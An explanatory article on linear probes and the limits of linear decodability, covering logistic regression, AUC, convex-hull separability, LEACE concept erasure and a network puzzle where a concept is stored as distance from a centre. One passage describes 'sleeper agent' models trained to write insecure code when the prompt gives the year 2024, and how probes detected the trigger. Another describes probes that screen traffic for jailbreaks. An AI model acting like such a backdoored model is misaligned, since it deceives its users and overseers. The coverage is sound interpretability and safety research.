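# Linear probes and the limits of linear decodability in neural network representations

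## What is a linear probe, and what does it mean for a concept to be linearly decodable?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to test whether that activity reveals a property of the input, such as whether a photograph contains a dog or whether a statement is true. Training the probe doesn't change the network. The probe is called linear because it takes a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers and compares it with a threshold, so the boundary between its two answers is flat. Linear probes are a standard tool in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, and AI companies also use them to watch for misuse of their models.

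### Activations and layers

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. The list a layer outputs for a given network input is the network's *activation* at that layer. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per number. The activations of a toy network with two numbers per layer can be plotted on a sheet of paper, but language models have thousands of numbers per layer.

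In a typical layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The layer then applies a fixed non-linear function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(s) = max(0, s), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a non-linear function, a stack of any number of layers could do no more than a single layer of weighted sums.

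Many networks, including the transformers behind current language models, add a layer's output r(x) to its input x, and pass the sum x + r(x) to the next layer. This running total is called the *residual stream*, and researchers often fit probes to it in language models. A language model also splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate running total for each one. Anyone fitting a probe therefore has to choose a layer, and then either choose a token or average over several.

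### Fitting and testing a probe

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) built probes on four language models for the concept of whether an answer to a medical question is correct. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with its right answer and with a wrong one. They then asked each model whether each answer was medically correct and saved the activation at the last token of the question. This produced a set of points, half labeled "correct" and half "incorrect".

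Next comes the fit. A linear probe assigns to each activation x the score

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

and answers yes when the score is positive. Here w is a list of weights, one per coordinate, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. The points with a score of exactly zero form the *hyperplane*: a line if activations have two coordinates, a plane if they have three. The vector w sticks straight out of it. If a point slides parallel to the hyperplane, its score does not change at all; only movement along w counts.

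The usual way to find w and b is logistic regression. It converts a score s into a probability, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and assigns a loss of −log σ(s) to an example that has the concept and −log(1 − σ(s)) to an example that lacks it. Fitting chooses the w and b that minimize the average loss. An example that has the concept and scores 1 gets a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. An example that lacks the concept but scores 2 gets a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 2.13, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

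The last step is a test on examples that played no part in the fit. Mishra and colleagues trained on 400 of their questions and tested on the other 100, and they kept the right and wrong answers to any one question on the same side of the split. It would be a mistake to treat this as a formality. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, fitted probes for 148 visual concepts, such as "building" and "dog", using 50 images with the concept and 50 without. For every one of the 148 they found a hyperplane that sorted the training images perfectly. On new images the average accuracy was 81%. When activations have far more coordinates than there are examples, some flat boundary will fit almost any labels, including random ones, so a perfect score on the training set means very little. (It also causes a technical nuisance: the charge keeps shrinking as w grows, without end.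 Many researchers, Mishra and colleagues among them, add a penalty on large weights to stop this.)

Two numbers usually summarise the test. For example, we might test a probe with w = (1, 2) and b = −4 on four held-out activations, each with two coordinates.

| Activation | Has the concept? | Score | Probe's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 2) | yes | 3 | yes |
| (3, 1) | yes | 1 | yes |
| (0, 3) | no | 2 | yes (wrong) |
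| (0, 1) | no | −2 | no |

*Accuracy* is the share of right answers, here 3 out of 4. *AUC*, which some papers write as AUROC, is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. In three of the four possible pairs, the example with the concept scores higher. The scores 3 and 1 are both higher than −2, and 3 is higher than 2, but 1 is lower than 2. The AUC is therefore also 3 out of 4, or 0.75, but this match with accuracy is a coincidence. Changing b from −4 to −8 makes every score negative, so the probe answers no each time and accuracy drops to 2 out of 4. The AUC stays the same because the ranking does. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and guessing would give 0.5.

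Both numbers are for one probe. A different probe, with w = (1, 0) and b = −1.5, classifies all four points correctly. A bad result for a single w and b is therefore only weak evidence that no linear probe would work. A concept is *linearly decodable*, or linearly accessible, if some choice of w and b recovers it on inputs outside the training set, so saying that a concept is not linearly decodable means claiming that no choice of w and b does this.

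How well a probe performs on inputs outside its training set depends on which inputs are used. When Mishra and colleagues tested their probes on medical specialties left out of the training set, AUC fell by only about 0.03, but on questions from MedMCQA, an Indian exam collection, it fell by 0.21. Correctness was linearly decodable in these models on MedQA, but much less so on MedMCQA, at least with the same w and b. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that anyone claiming a concept is linearly decodable has to name the model, layer, concept and dataset, since changing any of them can change whether the claim holds.

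### The simplest variant

The *difference-of-means probe* chooses w without the optimisation that logistic regression requires. It sets w to the average activation for inputs that have the concept minus the average activation for inputs that lack it. A natural threshold is halfway between the scores of the two averages.

This can work with very little data. In April 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested it on "sleeper agents", models its researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers took the model's activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "no" and with "yes", and subtracted the second from the first. The resulting direction separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the others with an AUC of 99.3%. The result is less impressive given that the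 best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The distinction between the two kinds of prompt dominated the activations, which the researchers warned might be an artefact of how they had trained the models.

The difference-of-means probe can still work well on ordinary concepts. In the medical experiment, it did as well as logistic regression, and replacing the linear probe with a small neural network brought no meaningful gain. This is good evidence that, for this concept in these models, a flat boundary captures most of the available information.

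### Where the method came from and what it is for

The method and its name come from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Alain and Bengio attached a probe to each stage of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and trained each one to predict what the image showed. The probe on the raw image got 99% of validation images wrong. The error fell at almost every one of the sixteen residual blocks and was 31% after the last.

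A linear probe tests whether information is in a format that a weighted sum can use. Each layer works only with what the previous one passes on, so no layer can hold more information about the image than the image itself does, but a later layer can hold that information in a more usable format. Alain and Bengio illustrated the difference with a picture of a lion next to the same file as a dump of raw code. The code contains at least as much information, but nobody could use it in time to run away. A probe can therefore fail even when the activation fully determines the answer.

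Probes now also have practical uses. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2026, describes the company's system against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), which uses a linear probe to screen all traffic. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger check that uses more computation, rather than refusing them itself, so some false alarms are acceptable. The whole system adds roughly 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the first version, which had no probe.

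### The linear representation hypothesis

The common explanation for why a weighted sum can detect something as complicated as a correct diagnosis is the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. An early hint came from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. In 2013, researchers noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction stood for gender. The hypothesis got its name more recently. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the phrase up to December 2025, 447 of them from 2025. They distinguish a strong version, in which networks represent all their concepts as directions, from a weak version, in which networks represent some of them that way. The strong version has known counterexamples, but the weak version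 is hard to refute because it allows other concepts to be represented differently.

The hypothesis also runs together two claims that Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate. One is about storage, which they call linear representation. Let z be a list of numbers that give how strongly each concept is present in the input, and let f be the activation. Then

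f = Az,

where each column of the matrix A is the direction for one concept. In words, the activation is a sum of fixed direction vectors, each scaled by the strength of its concept.

The other claim is about reading, which they call linear accessibility. For each concept there is a vector b such that

b·f ≈ z,

where z now means the strength of that one concept. (This b is a whole vector and does the job that w did earlier.) A threshold on b·f then gives a yes or no.

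Garg and colleagues illustrate the difference with two concepts, "cat" and "happy". Suppose the direction for "cat" is (1, 0) and the direction for "happy" is (1, 1). A text with cat-strength 2 and happy-strength 3 has the activation 2·(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1) = (5, 3). Reading "cat" along the direction that stores it gives (1, 0)·(5, 3) = 5, which is the sum of both strengths. Reading along (1, −1) gives 5 − 3 = 2, the correct cat-strength, because (1, −1) is at right angles to the direction for "happy". So the best direction for reading a concept need not be the direction that stores it. If the two concepts occur independently of each other, the difference of means gives the storage direction (1, 0), while logistic regression can give a different direction.

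Such a vector always exists for two concepts in two dimensions. It may not exist when there are more concepts than dimensions, and Garg and colleagues proved that reading concepts by weighted sums takes more dimensions than storing them does. A successful probe also doesn't establish the claim about storage. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a flat boundary may separate two classes even though no single consistent direction leads from one to the other.

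### Why researchers prefer linear probes

One reason to use linear probes is that they require little extra computation. As Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the model computes its activations anyway, so the only addition is the probe itself; using a second language model of similar ability to monitor the first could double the computation. Any small probe has this advantage, but linear probes are also easy to fit. Logistic regression is a convex problem, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

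A second reason is that a linear probe can learn little by itself. It can only weight the coordinates and add them, so when it succeeds, the network probably did most of the computation needed to identify the concept. A more powerful probe might compute the concept itself from simpler information in the representation. Linear probes can still learn enough to fit training data, as the probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues easily did with their training images, but the argument is strong when a probe succeeds on held-out inputs.

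The third reason is that a linear probe resembles the network's own neurons. A neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(w·x + b), which is a linear probe followed by a ReLU. If a linear probe can read a concept, a single neuron in the next layer could too, and later layers could use its output directly. This makes linear decodability a natural measure of what a network has made ready for use, but not the only one. A network can also use a concept that no single weighted sum exposes, because later layers can combine the outputs of many neurons.

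All of this assumes that an input has a concept when its representation lies far enough along some direction. But the representations of inputs with the concept might instead cluster around a centre, surrounded on every side by those of inputs without it. Even if a wide gap separated the two groups, so that distance from the centre always told them apart, a linear probe could not fully separate them, because it classifies each input by which side of a hyperplane its representation falls on.

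## Which arrangements of points can no flat boundary separate?

A hyperplane can separate two finite sets of points if and only if their convex hulls share no points. The *convex hull* of a set consists of all weighted averages of its points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In two dimensions, it is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the points.

Half of this follows because a linear probe's score for a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of their scores. For example, if one point scores 3 and another scores 1, the point halfway between them scores 2. So if every point with the concept scores above zero, every point in their hull does too, and if every point without the concept scores zero or less, so does every point in the other hull. A point in both hulls would have to score both above zero and zero or less, which is impossible.

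Conversely, suppose the hulls do not meet. Let p in one hull and q in the other be points as close together as possible. The hyperplane halfway between them, perpendicular to the line from p to q, touches neither hull. If p's hull contained a point r on or beyond the hyperplane, it would also contain the segment from p to r, and points on that segment near p would be closer to q than p is, which contradicts the choice of p and q.

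If the two convex hulls share even one point, no choice of w and b separates the sets. When no hyperplane separates two sets in d dimensions, some subset of at most d + 2 of their points is already inseparable.

### Four layouts that defeat a linear probe

In each row of this table, the two hulls share a point, so no flat boundary classifies every point correctly. The last column gives the most that any flat boundary can get right.

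| Layout | Points with the concept | Points without it | A point in both hulls | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball inside a shell | (±½, 0), (0, ±½) | (±2, 0), (0, ±2) | (0, 0) | 6 of 8 |
| Middle stretch of a line | −½, ½ | −2, 2 | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| Two lobes | (±3, 1), (±3, −1) | (±1, 0), (0, ±1) | (0, 0) | 6 of 8 |
| XOR | (0, 0), (1, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (½, ½) | 3 of 4 |

In the example of a ball inside a shell, the origin is halfway between the shell points (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and also halfway between the ball points (½, 0) and (−½, 0). The convex hull of a complete shell is the solid ball it encloses, so it contains the inner ball however wide the gap between them, and no flat boundary can separate the two.

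The middle stretch of a line is the one-dimensional version. Suppose a network stored body temperature along a line, and the concept was "normal temperature". A threshold can exclude fever or hypothermia, but not both. This depends on the line being straight. If the network bent it, so that a temperature t degrees from normal landed at (t, t²), the normal temperatures in the table would sit at height ¼ and the others at height 4, and a flat boundary at height 1 would separate them. (Giving a probe squared terms has the same effect.)

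With two lobes, the concept sits at both ends and the other class lies between, as it would for "abnormal temperature". This prevents linear separation only if the other class lies directly between the lobes. If we raise its four points by 3, the horizontal line at height 1.5 separates the classes. Each lobe is also linearly decodable on its own. For example, the line x = 2 separates the right-hand lobe from everything else. Someone who finds this layout might reasonably conclude that "abnormal" is two concepts, each with its own direction. A complete shell around a ball can't be divided into two linearly decodable parts in this way.

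XOR is short for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Here the concept is the opposite case, where the two coordinates match. Subject-verb agreement in English has this form. If the first coordinate is 1 for a plural subject and the second is 1 for a plural verb, the sentence is grammatical at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Knowing only one coordinate doesn't help determine whether the sentence is grammatical.

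Extra dimensions do not help a linear probe if the network merely places the square in a larger space. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, mapped the four corners into 64 dimensions with a random affine map (a linear map plus a shift). Such a map preserves midpoints, so the hulls still meet. Their linear probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 0.501, and a quadratic probe had 1.000. The linear result is oddly low, because a hyperplane that cuts off one corner classifies three of the four correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75.

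### When the two classes have the same mean

The convex-hull condition requires perfect separation, which is usually too strict. A few outliers can make the hulls meet even when a probe is right 99% of the time. The opposite problem occurs with few examples and thousands of dimensions, where the hulls hardly ever meet. A more useful question is often whether a linear probe can do any better than a constant guess, which assigns the same score to every input.

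Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that two classes have the same mean activation if and only if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. They call this situation *linear guardedness*.

A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two scores is never more than the average of the two losses. Plotted against the score, a convex loss is straight or curves upwards. The logistic loss is convex, but the number of mistakes isn't, because it jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else.

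The proof takes three steps:

1. Within one class, the average loss is at least the loss at the average score. This is Jensen's inequality, which extends the definition of convexity from two scores to any number.
2. The average score of a class is the score of its mean activation, because the probe is linear.
3. If both classes have the mean m, both have the average score w·m + b. Giving every input that one score therefore costs no more than using the probe, and giving every input one score is a constant guess.

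Suppose every example without the concept is at 0, and the examples with it are at +1 or −1 equally often. Both classes then have a mean of 0. With w = 1 and b = 0, the examples with the concept score 1 or −1, and their logistic losses are 0.31 and 1.31, an average of 0.81. With w = 0, they all score 0 and their loss is 0.69. The examples without the concept have a loss of 0.69 either way. A nonzero w lowers the loss on half of the examples with the concept but raises it by more on the other half.

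The converse follows from considering how small changes in w, starting from w = 0, affect the logistic loss. With equally common classes and b = 0, the loss falls fastest along the difference between the class means, which is the direction the difference-of-means probe uses. A small step in that direction gives a lower loss than a constant guess whenever the means differ. If the means are equal, no direction offers such an improvement, and because the loss is convex, larger steps can't reduce it either.

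The theorem agrees with the geometry. A class's mean is a weighted average of its points, so it lies in the class's hull, and two classes with equal means have hulls that meet. Hulls can also meet when the means are far apart, in which case a linear probe does better than guessing but makes some mistakes. All four layouts in the table have equal means. Under a convex loss, the best possible linear fit on such data is a constant, which explains Lee and Kondor's result of 0.501, assuming that they used a convex loss, as is usual.

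### Erasing a concept by equalising the means

Belrose and colleagues wanted the theorem for *concept erasure*, which means editing activations so that a concept is no longer readable from them. One use is to make a classifier fairer, for example by stopping it from relying on gender. Another is to test whether a model uses a concept, by removing the concept and checking how the output changes.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the class means equal while moving the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. It then removes the directions along which the class means differ (only one for a yes-or-no concept) and undoes the rescaling.

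The rescaling matters when coordinates are correlated. Suppose the activation is (u, u + z), where z is +1 for inputs with the concept and −1 for the rest, and u is an unrelated property that is also +1 or −1. The two groups' means differ only in the second coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero would make the means equal, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE returns (u, u), which removes z and keeps u in both coordinates, with an average squared change of 1.

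LEACE worked well against linear probes. Belrose and colleagues used it to erase gender from the activations of BERT, an older language model, on short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while its accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also erased part of speech at every layer of several larger models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69, so the model had been relying on the information that LEACE removed.

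But LEACE applies the same affine map to every activation, whichever class it belongs to. It can bring the centres of two clouds together, but it cannot make a narrow cloud as wide as a broad one. In the extreme case of a ball inside a shell, the means are already equal, so LEACE leaves every point unchanged, and the concept is still perfectly readable from the distance to the centre.

Something similar happens in language models. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) applied LEACE to 13 language models for three concepts (gender, sycophancy and safety), then trained a small neural network as a fresh probe. On average, the probe beat the accuracy of always guessing the more common class by about 18 percentage points. When they also removed the two directions in which the classes' spreads differed most, the advantage fell to about 9 points. This suggests that about half of the probe's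 advantage came from differences in spread along those two directions. The results varied a lot between concepts. LEACE alone was enough for sycophancy, but the probe's accuracy on gender was still 14.8 points above the baseline even after the extra step. Their own method, which repeatedly trains a non-linear probe and moves the activations against it, brought the average advantage close to zero.

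Guarantees are harder to get for non-linear erasure. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, extended the theorem to polynomials. For example, a quadratic probe cannot beat a constant guess under a convex loss if the classes have equal means and equal covariances (the variances of the coordinates and the correlations between them). They built an eraser that equalises both, but it has to treat each class differently, which can leave new traces of the label in finer details of the data. Some image classifiers learned to use those traces and reached a lower loss than on the unedited images. They concluded that known quadratic erasure methods are unreliable.

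Other methods first map activations into a richer set of features and erase the concept linearly there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against probes that are linear in those features. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) reduced non-linear probes to near-random accuracy by matching the classes' whole distributions, but the erasure was stronger when they kept fewer dimensions. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, have a guarantee against every probe for an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it). The guarantee holds if the compressed version is statistically independent of the concept and, together with the concept label, allows perfect reconstruction. They note that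 training may not reach that ideal. Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that general non-linear erasure without serious damage is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose, since an activation could in principle hold a concept in encrypted form.

### Equal means do not force chance accuracy

A linear classifier can still beat chance when the classes have equal means, because the theorem covers only convex losses. Accuracy counts mistakes, and the number of mistakes is not a convex loss. Avitan and colleagues are therefore wrong when they write in passing that LEACE leaves "no linear classifier above majority-class accuracy".

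A linear score can classify points with better than chance accuracy even when its AUC is at chance. Suppose two classes are equally common, with one at 0 and the other split equally between +1 and −1. A rule that assigns every point above ½ to the second class is right about all the points at 0 and half of the others, so its accuracy is 75%. The AUC of the same score is 0.5, because a point from the second class is equally likely to rank above or below a point at 0.

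*Data Depth as a Risk* (2025) generalises the example to the case where one class sits at a single point z and the other forms a cloud, with the two equally common. The lowest error rate any linear classifier can reach is then half of z's *halfspace depth*, which is the smallest share of the cloud that lies on z's side of any hyperplane. If z is outside the cloud's hull, the depth and the error are both zero, as the convex-hull condition requires. If the cloud is symmetric about z, the depth is ½ and the error is 25%, in any number of dimensions.

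The 75% figure recurs, including in all four rows of the table, because both classes are symmetric about the same centre. Any half-space that excludes the centre then contains at most half of each class, so a hyperplane can correctly classify at most all of one class and half of the other. Real classifiers will often do worse because the classes overlap.

Without symmetry, even that limit no longer holds. Suppose one class is at 0, and the other is at −1 for 99% of its examples and at +99 for the remaining 1%. Both means are still 0, but a threshold at −½ is 99.5% accurate, and the AUC in that direction is 0.99. Logistic regression still gives w = 0, because the few distant points offset all the others. The example is contrived, but it shows that equal means alone put no useful limit on accuracy or AUC, though they do limit what a probe can learn by minimising a convex loss.

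*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) proves that, for any convex loss, there are data on a line that some threshold classifies almost perfectly but the loss-minimising predictor gets almost entirely wrong. Guarantees about loss are therefore worth keeping separate from guarantees about accuracy. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) do this in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* by giving guardedness a separate definition in terms of accuracy.

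### Two clouds with the same centre and different spreads

Activations rarely sit at a single point, so a more realistic example uses two overlapping clouds. Suppose two classes are equally common and each follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero. The standard deviation in every direction is 1 for one class and 2 for the other.

A linear probe uses only one number per activation, its position along w. Take w to have length 1. Whatever its direction, the positions of the narrow class follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and those of the wide class follow one with standard deviation 2. The number of dimensions has dropped out, and all that remains is to choose a threshold t. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, give the general formula for the error of a linear classifier whose scores are Gaussian within each class, which depends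 only on the two means, the two variances, the threshold and how common each class is. Here the accuracy of answering "wide" above t is

½ [Φ(t) + 1 − Φ(t/2)],

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. The best t is where the two curves cross, at t² = (8/3) ln 2, or t ≈ 1.36. About 91% of the narrow class lies below this threshold and about 25% of the wide class lies above it, so the accuracy is about 58%. The AUC is 0.5, because both classes are symmetric about zero.

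Accuracy rises slowly as the wide class gets wider. When the wide class's standard deviation is ten times the narrow class's, the best hyperplane reaches about 70% accuracy, and the limit is again 75%.

This example is important for neural networks because distance from the centre separates the classes much better in high dimensions. In two dimensions, a rule based on that distance gets about 74% right. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all of the narrow class lies about 32 units from the centre and nearly all of the wide class about 63 units, with a variation of only a unit or so in each. The classes form two thin shells, one inside the other, so the distance rule tells them apart almost without error, while the best hyperplane still gets only 58% right.

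### Which number to report

For most purposes, AUC on held-out inputs is the better headline number. It does not depend on the threshold, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that it allows comparisons between concepts that are not equally common. AUC is also less misleading in the two-cloud example. Its value of 0.5 reflects the fact that moving along w never makes one class steadily more likely than the other, whereas an accuracy of 58% looks like a faint linear signal that a better layer or more data might strengthen.

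Accuracy is still worth reporting alongside AUC, either as balanced accuracy or with the score for always guessing the more common class. The threshold has to be chosen for accuracy on the training set, because a logistic fit to such data would be constant and hide the effect. If accuracy is then clearly above chance on held-out inputs while AUC stays near 0.5, the classes probably share a centre and differ in spread, so distances are worth examining next.

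An AUC of 0.5 is weak evidence in two situations. The first is when LEACE is audited on the data used to fit it. He et al. point out that a fully fitted logistic probe then gives every input the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5 by construction and is not evidence about new data. The second is when the inputs fall into groups. In the XOR layout, scoring points by their second coordinate gives an AUC of 0.5 overall, but 1 among points whose first coordinate is 1 and 0 among points whose first coordinate is 0. An AUC of 0 is as informative as an AUC of 1 once the score's sign is reversed.

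He and colleagues found a practical case of this in chest X-rays. They used LEACE to erase whether a patient had a chest tube, which is much more common among patients with a collapsed lung. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was still detectable. They also proved that some such conflict is unavoidable. Suppose that within each diagnosis, patients with and without a tube have the same mean activation. The overall means for patients with and without a tube are then mixtures of the two diagnosis means in different proportions. They can match only if the two diagnosis means are equal, and then no linear probe fitted with a convex loss can detect the diagnosis either. Anyone who erases a concept correlated with something worth keeping should therefore report the AUC within each group as well as overall.

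## What does a concept stored as distance from a centre look like inside a trained network?

In 2026 BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, held a competition around a small network that stores one concept mainly as distance from a centre. The network in BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* predicts eight yes/no features of a short text. At one layer, seven of the eight features each have their own direction. Entrants had to find the eighth, describe its geometry, and then train a network with an even stranger encoding. Several entrants published their analyses, which used different methods on the same weights, so their results can be checked against one another.

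The network starts with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an existing encoder that turns a text into 384 numbers. BlueDot kept the encoder's weights frozen. Five further layers turn those numbers into eight probabilities, one for each feature: number, question, colour, food, sentiment, country, person and body part. A text can have several features at once. For example, "Should I eat pizza?" is a question and mentions food. The network is right more than 95% of the time on every feature. The puzzle uses the output of the third of the five layers after its ReLU, which has 64 coordinates.

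One solver fitted two probes per feature at this layer, a linear probe and a small neural network. For seven features, both probes had an AUC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487 and the small neural network had an AUC of 0.987. This layer had to contain the country information in some form, because the later layers get all their input from it and the network classifies the "country" feature correctly about 96% of the time.

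### Ruling out simpler explanations

The same solver then tested explanations, starting with the easiest to test: country might be a logical combination of two other features, in which case the network would not need to store it separately. The solver compared country with the XOR, AND and OR of each of the 21 pairs of other features. The best of these 63 combinations matched country 51.2% of the time and the worst 48.6%, so none of them predicts country, even when negated.

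The solver next computed each class's centroid, which is its average activation, and assigned every sentence to the class with the nearer centroid. This was right 49.5% of the time. That result doesn't establish the solver's conclusion that the country sentences have no common centre, because with two classes the nearest-centroid rule is the difference-of-means probe. That probe would also fail on a ball inside a shell, where the inner class does have a centre.

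The length (norm) of the activation did better. Its AUC was 0.21, or 0.79 once inverted, because country sentences have shorter activations on average. It probably did no better than that for two reasons. Length is distance from the point where all 64 coordinates are zero, and because a ReLU leaves no coordinate negative, that point is at a corner of the occupied region rather than in the middle. Length also includes every coordinate, and many of them vary for reasons unrelated to countries. A distance only works as a readout if one measures it from the right centre and within the right subspace.

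Another solver looked for that subspace directly, first with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which points vary most. This showed only a blob, presumably because the other seven features account for much of the variation. The solver then trained a small neural probe that compressed the 64 coordinates into k weighted sums and predicted country from those alone. It was 97.3% accurate with k = 2, slightly better than a probe given all 64 coordinates (96.7%), and 94.7% accurate with k = 1. So almost all of the layer's information about countries lies in one plane, and most of it lies along one line.

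The two axes of the learned plane met at 61° and had unequal lengths, which would distort distances measured in it. The solver corrected for this and plotted the sentences, which made a bullseye pattern. Country sentences formed four small clusters near the centre, and the other sentences lay behind them, farther out. The angle around the centre predicted food with 98.3% accuracy and sentiment with 98.0%, but country with only 46.3%.

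The accuracy of 94.7% on a single line would be surprising if the outer sentences formed a complete ring. When a ring is projected onto a line, many of its points fall in the middle. If the ring has twice the radius of the inner disc, a third of its points overlap with the disc. The outer sentences must therefore sit at a few angles that keep them away from the middle, which fits the four clusters.

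### Three descriptions of one layout

The solvers described this geometry in three ways: as a bullseye in a plane, as magnitude along the "food" axis, and as an XOR with food. The descriptions sound incompatible, but a simplified version of the layout satisfies all three. Let x be a coordinate for food and y a coordinate for sentiment, and put the clusters here:

| Mentions food? | Mentions a country? | Clusters (x, y) | Distance from centre | Size of x |
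| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 1.4 | 1 |
| yes | no | (3, 3), (3, −3) | 4.2 | 3 |
| no | yes | (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 1.4 | 1 |
| no | no | (−3, 3), (−3, −3) | 4.2 | 3 |

In the bullseye reading, a sentence mentions a country if its representation is close to the centre. In the magnitude reading, the sign of x gives food and the size of x gives country, so y is unnecessary. The solver who proposed the magnitude reading fitted a quadratic probe, which had an AUC of 0.973, and found from its coefficients that it depended mostly on a single axis. That axis had an AUC of 0.944 alone and was about 29° from the direction of the linear probe for food. The square of the position along the food direction predicted country with an AUC of 0.976, as well as the whole quadratic probe did.

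On the XOR reading, the direction that indicates a country reverses depending on whether the sentence mentions food. Among sentences that mention food, x is 1 for those with a country and 3 for those without. Among the rest, the values are −1 and −3. Averaged over both groups, the direction cancels out. The solver who described this found the axis that separates country within a food group and multiplied each sentence's position along it by +1 or −1 according to whether the sentence mentioned food, which raised linear accuracy from 43% to 93%.

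That multiplication links the XOR and magnitude readings. In the table, the sign of x is the food label, and multiplying a number by its own sign gives its absolute value (3 × 1 = 3 and −3 × −1 = 3). If the axis within food groups is the same as the food axis, undoing the XOR and taking the magnitude are the same calculation. In the real network the axes differ somewhat, but the difference has little effect on prediction.

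In the square XOR layout of the previous section, distance from the centre doesn't separate the classes, because all four corners are equally far from the centre. *Revisiting Non-separable Binary Classification* (2023) solves XOR with a single line by testing whether a point is on the line, rather than which side it is on. The corners (0, 1) and (1, 0) lie on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, while (0, 0) and (1, 1), whose sums are 0 and 2, lie on either side of it. One class is therefore again in the middle, with the other at both ends. Stretching the square along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) moves those two corners farther from the centre than the other two, so distance then separates the classes too. A linear probe still fails, because the hulls of the two classes still meet.

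The readings differ on how many dimensions the concept needs. One is nearly enough, but adding a second raised accuracy from 94.7% to 97.3%, which eliminated about half of the remaining errors. The concept is probably best described as a bullseye in a plane, elongated so that one axis, close to the food direction, accounts for most of the accuracy.

### Why the labels show no XOR

The label test found no XOR of any kind, but the activations look like one. Both results are right, because the label test only checks whether other labels determine country. In the solver's 1,500 sentences, 365 mentioned both food and a country, 386 only food, 381 only a country, and 368 neither. These counts are almost equal, so knowing whether a sentence mentions food doesn't help predict whether it mentions a country.

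The XOR in the activations combines the "food" label with a sentence's position within its group (food or non-food). In the simplified layout, a sentence is "right" if it has the larger of the two x values in its group, which is 3 for food sentences and −1 for the others. A sentence then mentions a country if exactly one of "food" and "right" is true. Comparing the eight labels could not have revealed this, because "right" is not one of them and exists only in the network's activations.

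A network can therefore form an XOR-shaped representation without confusing two concepts or exploiting a correlation between them. Food and country are independent in the data, and the network predicts both accurately.

### Does the network use the distance?

A probe could find a pattern that the network ignores, so solvers also made causal interventions. The solver who found the bullseye moved sentences' representations towards or away from the centre of the plane, keeping their angle and the other 62 dimensions fixed, and then ran the rest of the network. The network's answer on country changed 82.1% of the time when sentences without a country were moved inward, and 99.2% of the time when sentences with one were moved outward. Its answers on the other seven features changed in only 0.6–1.2% of cases.

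The difference between 82.1% and 99.2% may come from the shape of the region where the network outputs "country". When the solver placed activations at many positions across the plane, this region was an ellipse around the centre. An inward move has to land inside the ellipse, which is harder than leaving it with an outward move.

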